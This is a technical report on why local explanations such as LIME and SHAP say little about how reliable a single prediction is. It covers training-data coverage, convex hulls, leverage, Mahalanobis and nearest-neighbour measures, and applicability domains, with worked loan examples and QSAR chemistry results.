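# How Far to Trust a Single Prediction: Training-Data Coverage, Neighbouring Cases and Extrapolation as Context for Local Explanations

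## What does a local explanation leave out?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer program fits to past cases to predict new ones. A bank, for example, can collect records of its past borrowers. Each record contains a few facts about the borrower, called features, and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the recorded outcomes as well as it can. The resulting rule, called the trained model, uses a new applicant's features to make a prediction. Developers usually test the model on past cases kept out of training and report its average error.

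Someone acting on a single prediction needs to know how reliable that prediction is, which a model's average error does not show. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not how reliable the test is on average. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, give two reasons why a low average error does not guarantee that a single prediction is reliable. The new cases may come from a different population than the cases used to test the model, and a model with a low average error can still make large errors on some types of input.

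A local explanation can help someone with a single case by explaining why the model made that prediction, usually with a weight for each feature. These weights carry almost no information about whether the model had enough relevant data to predict the case well.

### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. LIME takes the new case $x$, makes thousands of variants of it by switching some of its features off, and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each variant $z$. It gives each variant a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades, so that variants close to $x$ count most. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$, with only a handful of features, by minimising

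$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 .$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, starts from the requirement that the contributions of the features add up to the prediction:

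$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i .$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the base value, the prediction expected without knowing any feature of the case, and $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. If the model is linear and the features are independent, the contribution is $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$, the model's weight for the feature times the applicant's value minus the average value.

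Local explanations can expose some bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and LIME showed that it relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set, so anyone who saw only that figure would have trusted it.

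### The same explanation on different evidence

A linear model of default risk has three features, debt, late payments and age, with weights of 2, 1 and 0 and training-data averages of 1, 1 and 40. Two applicants both have debt 3 and two late payments, but one is 38 years old and the other is 85. For both, SHAP gives debt a contribution of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, late payments 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, and age 0. The two predictions are equal, and so are their explanations. But if the training data contain hundreds of borrowers aged about 38 with similar debts and nobody over 70, the first prediction rests on many similar cases and the second on none. Age may really make no difference to repayment. If it begins to matter at 75, however, the training data contain no records that could show this, and the explanation still gives age a contribution of zero.

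This is because the formula takes only the weights and one average per feature from the training data. An average of 50 can come from a thousand borrowers near 50 or from five hundred at 20 and five hundred at 80. LIME's regression uses even less, because it fits its linear model only to outputs of the model under study, not to recorded outcomes.

In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024) used SHAP to explain temperature forecasts for 11 Australian sites. They note that SHAP helps explain how the model reached an output but gives no insight into whether the output is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that the explanation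 increases trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because the mistake is a reasonable one. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier, but it does not help someone who has to act on the label.

The same paper includes an experiment on whether LIME helps users decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. Simulated users with LIME explanations sorted the predictions almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 100) between 91.8 and 96.7. So LIME is good at exposing reliance on features that a person already distrusts. The score did not take into account whether the predictions were correct or how many similar training cases there were.

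### The density principle and the local fit principle

Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, put names to what is missing. Their tutorial, for a conference on fairness and accountability, borrows from reliability engineering, the discipline that checks whether bridges and power plants perform as intended. Once a model is in use, they recommend auditing its output for each new input and rejecting the outputs that fail. They give two criteria for the audit:

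- Under the density principle, a prediction is reliable only if the new case resembles the training data.
- Under the local fit principle, a prediction is reliable only if the model was accurate on similar cases.

Schulam and Saria call these two ideas criteria and credit both to 1992 work by Leonard and colleagues, which predates the names.

A prediction can pass one test and fail the other. The documentation of RelAI, a Python library that implements both principles, describes two ways in which a model with good test results can still predict poorly for a new case. The population may change over time or from place to place, so that new cases no longer resemble the training set. Or the model may fit one part of the data badly, and the new case may fall in that part. A prediction can therefore be unreliable even when the training set contains many similar cases, if the model got half of them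 wrong.

According to *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), even a perfectly fair sample of the true population will contain no examples from large parts of the space of possible cases, because cases there are rare. Rare cases are often the ones that matter. The temperature model of Han and colleagues consists of decision trees, which do not extrapolate, so its forecasts may be inaccurate when an input lies beyond anything in the training period, as with a new record high. To counter this, the forecasters rescaled the inputs so that their values in the training and forecast periods mostly overlapped. Without this step, the typical error rose by an average of 0.26 °C across the sites, and by 0.68 °C at Mount Isa.

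Both principles depend on what counts as "similar", so applying them requires a measure of distance. A reliability signal is a number or display, other than the explanation, that indicates how likely one prediction is to be wrong. Most of these signals are ways of defining "similar". Extrapolation measures quantify the density principle, the trust score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, and tools such as RelAI combine both principles.

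### Why the model's own confidence does not settle it

Most classifiers already attach a number to each prediction. A neural network computes a score for every class and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials. The largest probability is often not the chance that the prediction is right, though users tend to read it that way. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions made at 80% are correct. Schulam and Saria cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that the softmax probabilities of large networks are not calibrated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

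Developers can correct poor calibration on cases that resemble the training data, but far from the data a network's structure can itself cause overconfidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type that sets negative intermediate values to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. Within that region every class score changes linearly, so the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the factor, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a probability approaching 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Ten times as far out, the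 gap is roughly 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998%.

The theorem holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, and in a trained network they hardly ever do. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard fix for overconfidence, only moves the problem further from the training data. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Their scores fade with distance from the training points, so their predictions fall back to equal probabilities for all classes. The theorem's one real restriction is that inputs must have no upper limit. This is true of a borrower's debt but not of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

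Even if the probabilities were as good as possible, a single number would not distinguish between two different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If you know for certain that the coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If you know nothing about the coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, averaging over the biases also gives 1/2.

### Missing data and noisy outcomes

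The two coins differ in the source of their uncertainty. Researchers call uncertainty from noisy outcomes *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what remains even with "perfect knowledge of the true distribution". Suppose a thousand past borrowers had exactly the same features as a new applicant, and 300 of them defaulted. The model can learn the 30% default rate very accurately, but whether this applicant will default remains uncertain. If an applicant is unlike any past borrower, the uncertainty is epistemic, because nobody knows whether the right figure is 3% or 60%.

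The lender's options also differ. Another thousand records of the same kind will barely help with the first applicant, but a new feature might, if it separates those who repaid from those who did not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. Adding the feature can therefore replace some of the noise with ignorance. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the chosen features and family of models.

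More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks usually define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All training cases come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second region, the outcome equals a hidden value, 0 or 1, which has no effect on the first region. More cases from the first region therefore give no information about the hidden value, which a single case from the second would reveal. If a small fraction of the data does come from the second region, the sample size needed to learn the value is inversely proportional to that fraction. The two regions share no information by design, and real data are rarely divided so strictly. But a lender that never lends to a certain kind of applicant is in much the same position,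 however many other loans it records.

Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, are harder to measure separately than to define. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human labellers just as well as aleatoric ones. It concludes that no exact split is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and attributes the problem to the concepts themselves, because researchers have used them for several distinct quantities, some based on density, some on information and some on variance. These are good reasons to distrust any display that divides a model's uncertainty into two exact percentages. The practical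 question remains whether a prediction is uncertain because there are too few similar cases or because similar cases had different outcomes. The density principle addresses the first possibility. The local fit principle detects both the second and poor model fit, but cannot by itself distinguish them.

### Nine loans and three applicants

A data set small enough to work through by hand can illustrate all of this. A lender has nine past loans, of which four were repaid and five ended in default. Each loan has two features, say debt and late payments, scaled so that one unit counts the same on both. The model has made a prediction for each of three new applicants.

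| Case | Position (debt, late payments) | Outcome or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Past loans | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | repaid |
| Past loans | (4,4), (5,4), (4,5), (5,5), (9,1) | defaulted |
| Applicant A | (0.5, 0.5) | prediction: repay |
| Applicant B | (9, 2) | prediction: default |
| Applicant C | (3, 3) | prediction: repay |

One rule that yields these predictions adds the two features and predicts default if the sum exceeds 7. It also classifies all nine past loans correctly. The sum rises by one for each unit of either feature everywhere on the plane, so an explanation that lists each feature's local slope is the same for A, B and C.

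The prediction for A has the most support from past loans, because A sits in the middle of four past borrowers who all repaid. B is predicted to default, and the only past loan nearby did end in default, but one default may be bad luck, and the other eight loans are far away. C is predicted to repay but lies in the gap between the two main groups, somewhat nearer to the defaulters. If the cut-off in the rule were lowered from 7 to 5, the rule would still get all nine past loans right, but its prediction for C would change to default.

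## Can an explanation rest on cases that never occur?

Four past borrowers surround applicant A, and all four repaid, so the prediction for A has good support. The explanation may have much less, because LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's contribution by running the model on altered versions of A, many of which resemble no borrower in the records.

For numerical data, LIME adds random noise to the features. In the version that Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, describe, the noise in each feature has the same spread as that feature has in the training data. LIME draws it without regard to how the features vary together. SHAP adds no noise, but it mixes the new case with real ones:

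1. Choose some features of the new case to keep.
2. Fill in the other features from a reference case, usually a row of the training data.
3. Run the model on the mixed row.
4. Repeat with many reference cases and average the outputs.
5. Do the same with one more feature kept. The change in the average is that feature's contribution for this choice of kept features.

Every value in a mixed row is real, but the combination may be impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old whose loan application a model rejected. The data also include life stage, which is determined by age and is always "middle" at 35. When SHAP keeps the applicant's age and fills in the rest from a 63-year-old, the model scores a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". With such rows included, life stage ranks first among the features and contributes +0.2299. When Lee and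 colleagues allowed only valid combinations, its contribution fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. They calculated both results over all combinations and all reference cases, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

The nine loans show why this matters even when nothing is strictly impossible. Suppose the model outputs 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and SHAP uses the nine loans as reference cases. It keeps A's debt and fills in nine different numbers of late payments, then keeps A's late payments and fills in nine different debts. Of these 18 mixed rows, eight lie more than three units from every past loan. Now compare two rules. One predicts default if debt and late payments add up to more than 7, the other if debt alone exceeds 3. Both get all nine loans right, and both predict that A will repay. Their explanations differ:

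| Rule | Contribution of debt | Contribution of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sum above 7 | −3/9 | −2/9 |
| Debt above 3 | −5/9 | 0 |

The whole difference comes from four mixed rows, at (4, 0.5) and (5, 0.5), where there are no past loans. Each explanation is true of its own rule, but the data don't support one rule over the other, so they provide no evidence about whether late payments matter for A.

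Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Lee and colleagues describe a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and standard SHAP is true to the model. This can be useful. If age fixes life stage, no realistic applicant can reveal which of the two columns the model uses, and an auditor looking for a forbidden feature may need to know. But unrealistic inputs can also mislead the auditor. The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *Local Explanations* describe an attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, in which a biased model handles real cases and an unbiased one handles anything that looks artificial. Explanations built from artificial inputs then describe mostly the unbiased model. Someone deciding whether to trust one prediction learns little from the model's behaviour on applicants who cannot exist.

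### The choice of reference cases

SHAP's base value is an average prediction, so the contributions depend on which cases are averaged. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation therefore makes sense only together with its reference cases. In the earlier linear model, an applicant's debt of 3 contributed +4 to the predicted risk when compared with the average for all borrowers. If the comparison is with defaulters only, whose average debt is, say, 4, the same debt in the same model contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2.

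Woźnica and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They trained a credit model on ten variables and explained its prediction for one customer who had defaulted. When this customer was compared with all customers, or with those who repaid, monthly income was the most important variable. When the comparison was with other defaulters, the number of payments over 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more, and the contribution of revolving credit changed sign. In a model of footballers' market value, a goalkeeper's reflexes score of 82 raised his predicted value when he was compared with all players, raised it less when he was compared with all goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers.

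They conclude that the reference group has to match the question. "Why is this player worth more than average?" and "What would make him a top goalkeeper?" need different groups. In an audit, the choice of group can also be used to manipulate the explanation. They altered a heart-disease data set so that each variable kept nearly the same distribution and the model's predictions changed by only 0.07 on average. Even so, a clear upward trend in the plot of the average prediction against one variable disappeared. So they want auditors to specify the data in advance and suggest the training data as a good choice.

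A well-chosen group can also remove some impossible combinations, since mixing one goalkeeper's values with another's still describes a plausible player. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) takes this further by picking reference cases that resemble the anomaly being explained. However, the explanation then answers a narrower question. If the reference cases are all nearly as unusual as the anomaly, the explanation cannot show what sets it apart from normal consumption.

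### Text with missing words

Methods for explaining text classifiers usually remove words or replace them with a special mask token. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) don't find the usual objection to this strong enough. The objection is that a drop in confidence might come from the strangeness of the input and not from the lost word. They reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because removing the word lowered that model's confidence.

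Their own argument is that a model's output on an altered input may not reflect what it learned from data. Suppose developers train BERT, a widely used language model, to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, they replace the word with the mask token and compare the outputs. The classifier never saw the mask token in this training, so its output there depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects those weights and settings.

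Hase and colleagues propose fixing this by adding such inputs to the training data. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. To test the method, they trained ten BERT models, each from a different random start, on a benchmark of sentence pairs. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from test inputs and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell by up to 22.9 percentage points less in models with the extra training than in ordinary ones. Across six data sets, the extra training lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points.

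Retraining also made the explanations look worse. One common score, comprehensiveness, measures how far confidence falls when the supposedly important words are removed. With explanations found by random search, it was up to 24 points lower for the retrained models. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument that words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find on unfamiliar inputs, and that part of the ordinary models' good score therefore came from those inputs. Retraining requires access to the training process, and the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, not the original one. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that it removes all influence of the random start.

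*LIME-LLM* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged but produces the altered texts differently. Deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", so this method has a language model write fluent variants instead.

### Sampling near the training data

For tables, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *CHILLI*, propose a similar repair to LIME. Their method picks a training case $x'$, with nearby cases more likely, and places the altered input at a random point on the line between it and the new case:

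$$z = x + I\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le I \le 1 .$$

CHILLI also gives each feature its own measure of distance, so that 23:00 and midnight count as neighbours. For a model of motorway traffic, LIME produced inputs with negative numbers of vehicles, and because it adds noise to each feature independently, it could put rush-hour traffic at three in the morning. The model often predicted a negative traffic volume for LIME's inputs. CHILLI's inputs stayed within realistic limits. Over 25 cases from each data set, the gap between the explanation's output and the model's was on average 75% smaller for CHILLI than for LIME on the traffic data and 58% smaller on the weather data. If Anwar and colleagues scored each method on its own altered inputs, as their description suggests, some of this improvement may be because a straight line fits a smaller region more easily.

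Interpolation does not guarantee realistic inputs either. The point halfway between applicant A and the defaulter at (4,4) is (2.25, 2.25), which is in the gap between the two groups.

Other methods change how SHAP fills in the missing features. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes them from the training cases that are closest on the features kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that when a method uses a second model to generate realistic inputs, somebody has to check that model too. Lee and colleagues avoid a second model by using rules from the database, such as "age determines life stage". Their software discovers some of these rules in the data, which can go wrong in a small table. If only one applicant is 35, age appears to determine everything else about that person, so users should review the discovered rules.

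None of these methods can supply real data where there are none. For applicant C, who has no close neighbours, they either use distant loans or generate artificial points in the gap.

### How MAPLE detects a hidden jump

MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, introduced, uses no invented inputs to build its explanation. It starts with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort the training cases into small groups. A training case gets weight whenever a tree puts it in the same group as the new case:

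$$w_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_{ik}}{n_k} .$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of training case $i$, $K$ is the number of trees, $s_{ik}$ is 1 if tree $k$ puts case $i$ in the same group as the new case and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of training cases in the new case's group. Plumb and colleagues call the weighted cases the local training distribution. MAPLE fits a linear model to them, and the model's coefficients are the explanation.

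All local linear explanations can miss a sudden jump in the prediction near the case being explained, and the weights help reveal it. Suppose the risk of default is 5% for debts up to 50 and 40% above that, and an applicant has a debt of 48. The trees split at 50, so nearly all the weight goes to borrowers below the jump, where risk is flat. Debt gets a coefficient of about zero, although increasing it by just over 2 would raise the predicted risk from 5% to 40%. A plot of the weighted borrowers' debts reveals the jump, because the debts are not centred on 48 and stop abruptly at 50. If the plot looks centred, a second check is to move the case along the whole range of debt and see whether the group of weighted borrowers shifts smoothly or changes all at once.

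Plumb and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 200 cases and five features, only one of which affected the outcome. When the effect was a straight line, the 20 most influential training cases were roughly centred on the new case, except near the ends of the range. When the effect was a step, the influential cases formed separate, off-centre groups. An off-centre group can therefore mean either a step or the edge of the data, and a user would want to know about both.

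Another experiment compared MAPLE with LIME as an explainer of a separate model on eight data sets. Near the new case, MAPLE predicted that model's output more accurately on seven data sets, with no significant difference on the eighth. In a wider neighbourhood, LIME did significantly better on the three data sets with the most features (70 to 103). The test points were random noise around each case, so the comparison did not measure any benefit from MAPLE staying close to real data.

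### Faithful, stable and right

An explanation can match the model yet change from run to run, and even a perfectly stable explanation may be of a wrong prediction. Amparore and colleagues measure local fidelity as how often the explanation and the model agree on altered inputs around the new case. They measure stability by repeating the explanation and checking how far the lists of top features overlap. In one example, where a model predicted a person's caffeine use, LIME's fidelity was 0.762 and SHAP's was 0.375, but over 50 runs SHAP always produced the same four features and LIME did not. LIME has an advantage on the fidelity score because it fits its linear model on the same kind of noisy inputs. SHAP's explanations also begin to vary when there are more than about 11 features, because the software then samples combinations instead of trying them all.

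Amparore and colleagues then split 500 cases from a heart-risk data set into correct and incorrect predictions. Explanation stability hardly differed between the two groups, so a stable explanation does not indicate that the prediction is right.

Data context helps with fidelity because it confines the comparison to inputs that could occur. It helps less with stability. Realistic neighbours allow a fairer test of whether similar cases get similar explanations, but variation between runs comes mainly from sampling, and more samples reduce it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that a new set of reference cases changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so some disagreement between explanations isn't noise.

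Explanations of a finished model use its outputs and not the recorded outcomes, so even with better reference cases they cannot show whether a prediction is right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that fill in missing features differently, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, though explanations made the participants more confident. Evidence about correctness has to come from the training cases: how many resemble the new case, what their outcomes were, and how often the model got them wrong.

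## Is the new case well covered by the training data?

Applying the density principle requires deciding which region of possible inputs the training data cover. A prediction for a case outside that region is an extrapolation. The boundary can be drawn in several ways, which can classify the same case differently. Of the three loan applicants, a common geometric definition places only B outside the data, while a definition that uses distances places only C outside.

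### Ranges and the convex hull

Under the crudest definition, a new case is covered if each of its values lies between the lowest and highest values for that feature in the training data. The nine past loans have debts from 0 to 9 and late payments from 0 to 5, so A, B and C are all covered. The check is fast, and a user can see at once which feature is out of range. But it checks each feature separately, so an applicant with debt 9 and five late payments would also pass, although the nearest past loan is four units away.

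The convex hull takes combinations into account. It is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training cases. With two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A case $x$ lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases $x_i$:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) give the example of training data with patients aged 25 to 60, in which all the Hispanic patients are between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is then within the range of each feature but outside the convex hull of the training data.

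A and C are inside the hull of the loan data, but B is outside. One edge of the hull runs from (5,5) to (9,1), where debt and late payments add up to 10, and for B they add up to 11. The nearest point of the hull to B is (8.5, 1.5), which is 0.7 units away. It is a weighted average of the loans at (9,1) and (5,5), with weights of seven eighths and one eighth.

C lies in the gap between the two groups of loans, but the hull includes that gap. This is the hull's main weakness. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that neither ranges nor hulls can detect empty regions in their interior.

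### How often models extrapolate

Models extrapolate very often under the hull definition. Yousefzadeh and Cao split each of three data sets into training and test cases, then looked for the point of the hull nearest to each test case. For features such as occupation, they allowed only points with a real category, because an average of "nurse" and "farmer" has no meaning.

In a census data set for predicting income, 52% of the 16,281 test cases were outside the hull of the 32,561 training cases. For 7% of the test cases, no training case had the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work. In a credit-risk data set from the company FICO, 54% were outside. The third data set had more than a million health records of American veterans with HIV. About 15% of its test records were outside, even though it had 838,860 training records and 23 features.

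A warning that goes off for half of all cases is of little use by itself, so Yousefzadeh and Cao also want models to report how far outside the hull a case lies and in which features. Their typical patient outside the hull was a 59-year-old man with an estimated kidney filtration rate of 5, where anything below 60 indicates kidney disease. The nearest point of the hull had a rate of 88, a difference a doctor would want to know about.

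The distances are harder to interpret. That patient lies 189 units from the hull, and the published values show that this figure mixes raw units. His platelet count makes up 42% of the squared distance, while his creatinine, which is ten times that of the nearest point and another sign of kidney failure, makes up 0.3%. In the credit example, some account counts are recorded as −8, which is probably a code for missing information, but the calculation apparently treats it as a quantity.

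Yousefzadeh and Cao also say that a case outside the hull need not come from a different population. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that models make more mistakes on cases outside it. The share of new cases that fall outside the hull grows with the number of features, and with hundreds of features almost every new case does.

### Distance from the centre of the data

Ranges and hulls give a yes or a no. Leverage, a quantity from linear regression, gives a number. Let $X$ be the table of training features, with one row per case and an extra column of ones for the model's constant term. The leverage of a new case $x$, written in the same way, is

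$$h = x^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}x .$$

In a linear model whose outcomes are all equally noisy, $h$ is the variance that this noise causes in the prediction, divided by the variance of the noise. High leverage therefore means that the prediction would have been quite different if the same training cases had happened to have other outcomes.

The average leverage of the training cases is the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases. A common warning value is three times that average, $h^{*} = 3(p+1)/n$, for $p$ features and $n$ training cases. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026) models the biological effects of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It combines this rule with a check of the ranges.

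Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average training case, relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{T} S^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ contains the average of each feature and $S$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. In the loan data, borrowers with more debt tend to have more late payments. An applicant two units above average on both is at distance 1.0. An applicant two units above average on debt and two below average on late payments is at distance 1.6 because this combination goes against the pattern, although both applicants are at the same straight-line distance from the average.

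Leverage and Mahalanobis distance always rank cases in the same order, because $h = 1/n + D^2/(n-1)$. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) shows that many uncertainty formulas for other models, including neural networks, also have the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the features that the model itself uses. These formulas depend almost entirely on the inputs rather than the recorded outcomes.

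The applicants' leverages are 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.13 for C. With nine loans and two features, the warning value is 3 × 3/9 = 1, so no applicant exceeds it. More seriously, C has the lowest leverage and so appears to be the best covered. This is because C is close to the average loan, which has debt 3.2 and 2.3 late payments and lies in the gap, where there are no similar past borrowers. Distance from the centre works well as a measure of coverage when the training data form a single cloud, but can be badly misleading when they form several.

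### The nearest training case and the number of neighbours

Finding gaps requires comparing the new case with individual training cases. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training case, which is 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.4 for C. By this measure, C has the poorest coverage.

Nearest distance does not show whether the nearest training case is isolated or one of many. B's nearest neighbour is the isolated loan at (9,1), but B's nearest distance would be the same if that loan were the closest of a hundred loans in a cluster. Counting the training cases within a fixed radius solves this problem. With a radius of 1.5, A has four neighbours, and B and C have one each.

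| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ranges | yes | yes | yes |
| Inside the convex hull | yes | no | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average loan | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Distance to the nearest loan | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Loans within a radius of 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The count depends on the radius, so it means little without a good reason for choosing that radius. At a radius of 3, C has more neighbours than A (five compared with four), because the circle around C now reaches across the gap and includes loans from both groups.

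### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have worked on this for longer than most, partly because regulators required it. They use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its molecular structure. In November 2004, the OECD adopted five principles for judging such models, the third of which requires "a defined domain of applicability". REACH, the European Union's law on chemicals, came into force in 2007 and allows companies to use model predictions where experimental data are lacking, if they can show the model is valid.

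In this report, a model's applicability domain is the set of inputs for which its tested accuracy is expected to hold. A definition cited in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* is based on coverage. It describes the domain as the knowledge on which the model was developed, and adds that predictions should be made "by interpolation not extrapolation". *Quantitative structure-activation barrier relationship modeling for Diels-Alder ligations* reports a definition based on accuracy, in which the European centre for validating alternatives to animal tests described the domain as the space where the model predicts with a given reliability. Most methods measure coverage on the assumption that accuracy follows, but whether it does has to be tested.

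*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025), which covers models of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, found that 32 models, about 37% of the total, lacked an explicit applicability domain. It adds that no method for defining one is universally accepted.

An older family of methods applies a single distance limit everywhere, in crowded regions of the training data as well as sparse ones. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials using integrated data*, for example, calculates how far each training compound is from its $k$ nearest neighbours. A new compound is inside the domain if its average distance to its neighbours is at most the training average plus half a standard deviation.

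Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, replaced the single limit with one for each training compound. Their density k-nearest-neighbour method works as follows:

1. For each training compound, calculate the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training set.
2. From these averages, calculate a reference value $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of them lie. This is a standard cut-off for outliers.
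3. For each training compound $i$, find all other training compounds within the reference value. Their average distance from $i$ is the compound's own threshold $t_i$.
4. If a training compound has no neighbours within the reference value, give it the smallest threshold in the training set.
5. A new compound is inside the domain if it lies within $t_i$ of at least one training compound $i$. The number of training compounds for which this holds serves as a measure of reliability.

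In a simulated data set of 48 clustered points and two distant ones, the two distant points got the minimum threshold of 0.42. A new point very close to one of them would still be inside the domain, but with a count of only one, which is a reason for caution. The choice of $k$ has little effect unless $k$ is very small, and Sahigara and colleagues suggest the cube root of the number of training compounds as a default.

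They tested the method on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in fish, with 378 training compounds and 95 test compounds. The table shows some of the results. $Q^2$ measures the accuracy of predictions inside the domain, where 1 is perfect.

| Definition of the domain | Test compounds inside | $Q^2$ inside |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 95 | 0.797 |
| Ranges | 95 | 0.797 |
| Convex hull | 73 | 0.789 |
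| Mahalanobis distance | 89 | 0.791 |
| Average distance to 5 nearest, single limit | 87 | 0.797 |
| Density k-nearest-neighbour | 91 | 0.803 |
| Density estimate with tuned width | 66 | 0.831 |

The density estimate in the last row places a small bell curve on every training compound and adds up the curves' heights at the new compound.

The ranges excluded no compounds. The hull excluded 22, and its $Q^2$ implies that the model predicted these better on average than the 73 the hull kept. The density k-nearest-neighbour method excluded only four compounds, whose average squared error was higher than that of the rest, largely because of one of them. The tuned density estimate brought the clearest gain in accuracy, but only by excluding 29 of the 95 compounds. With a single test set of this size, a few compounds can change how the methods rank.

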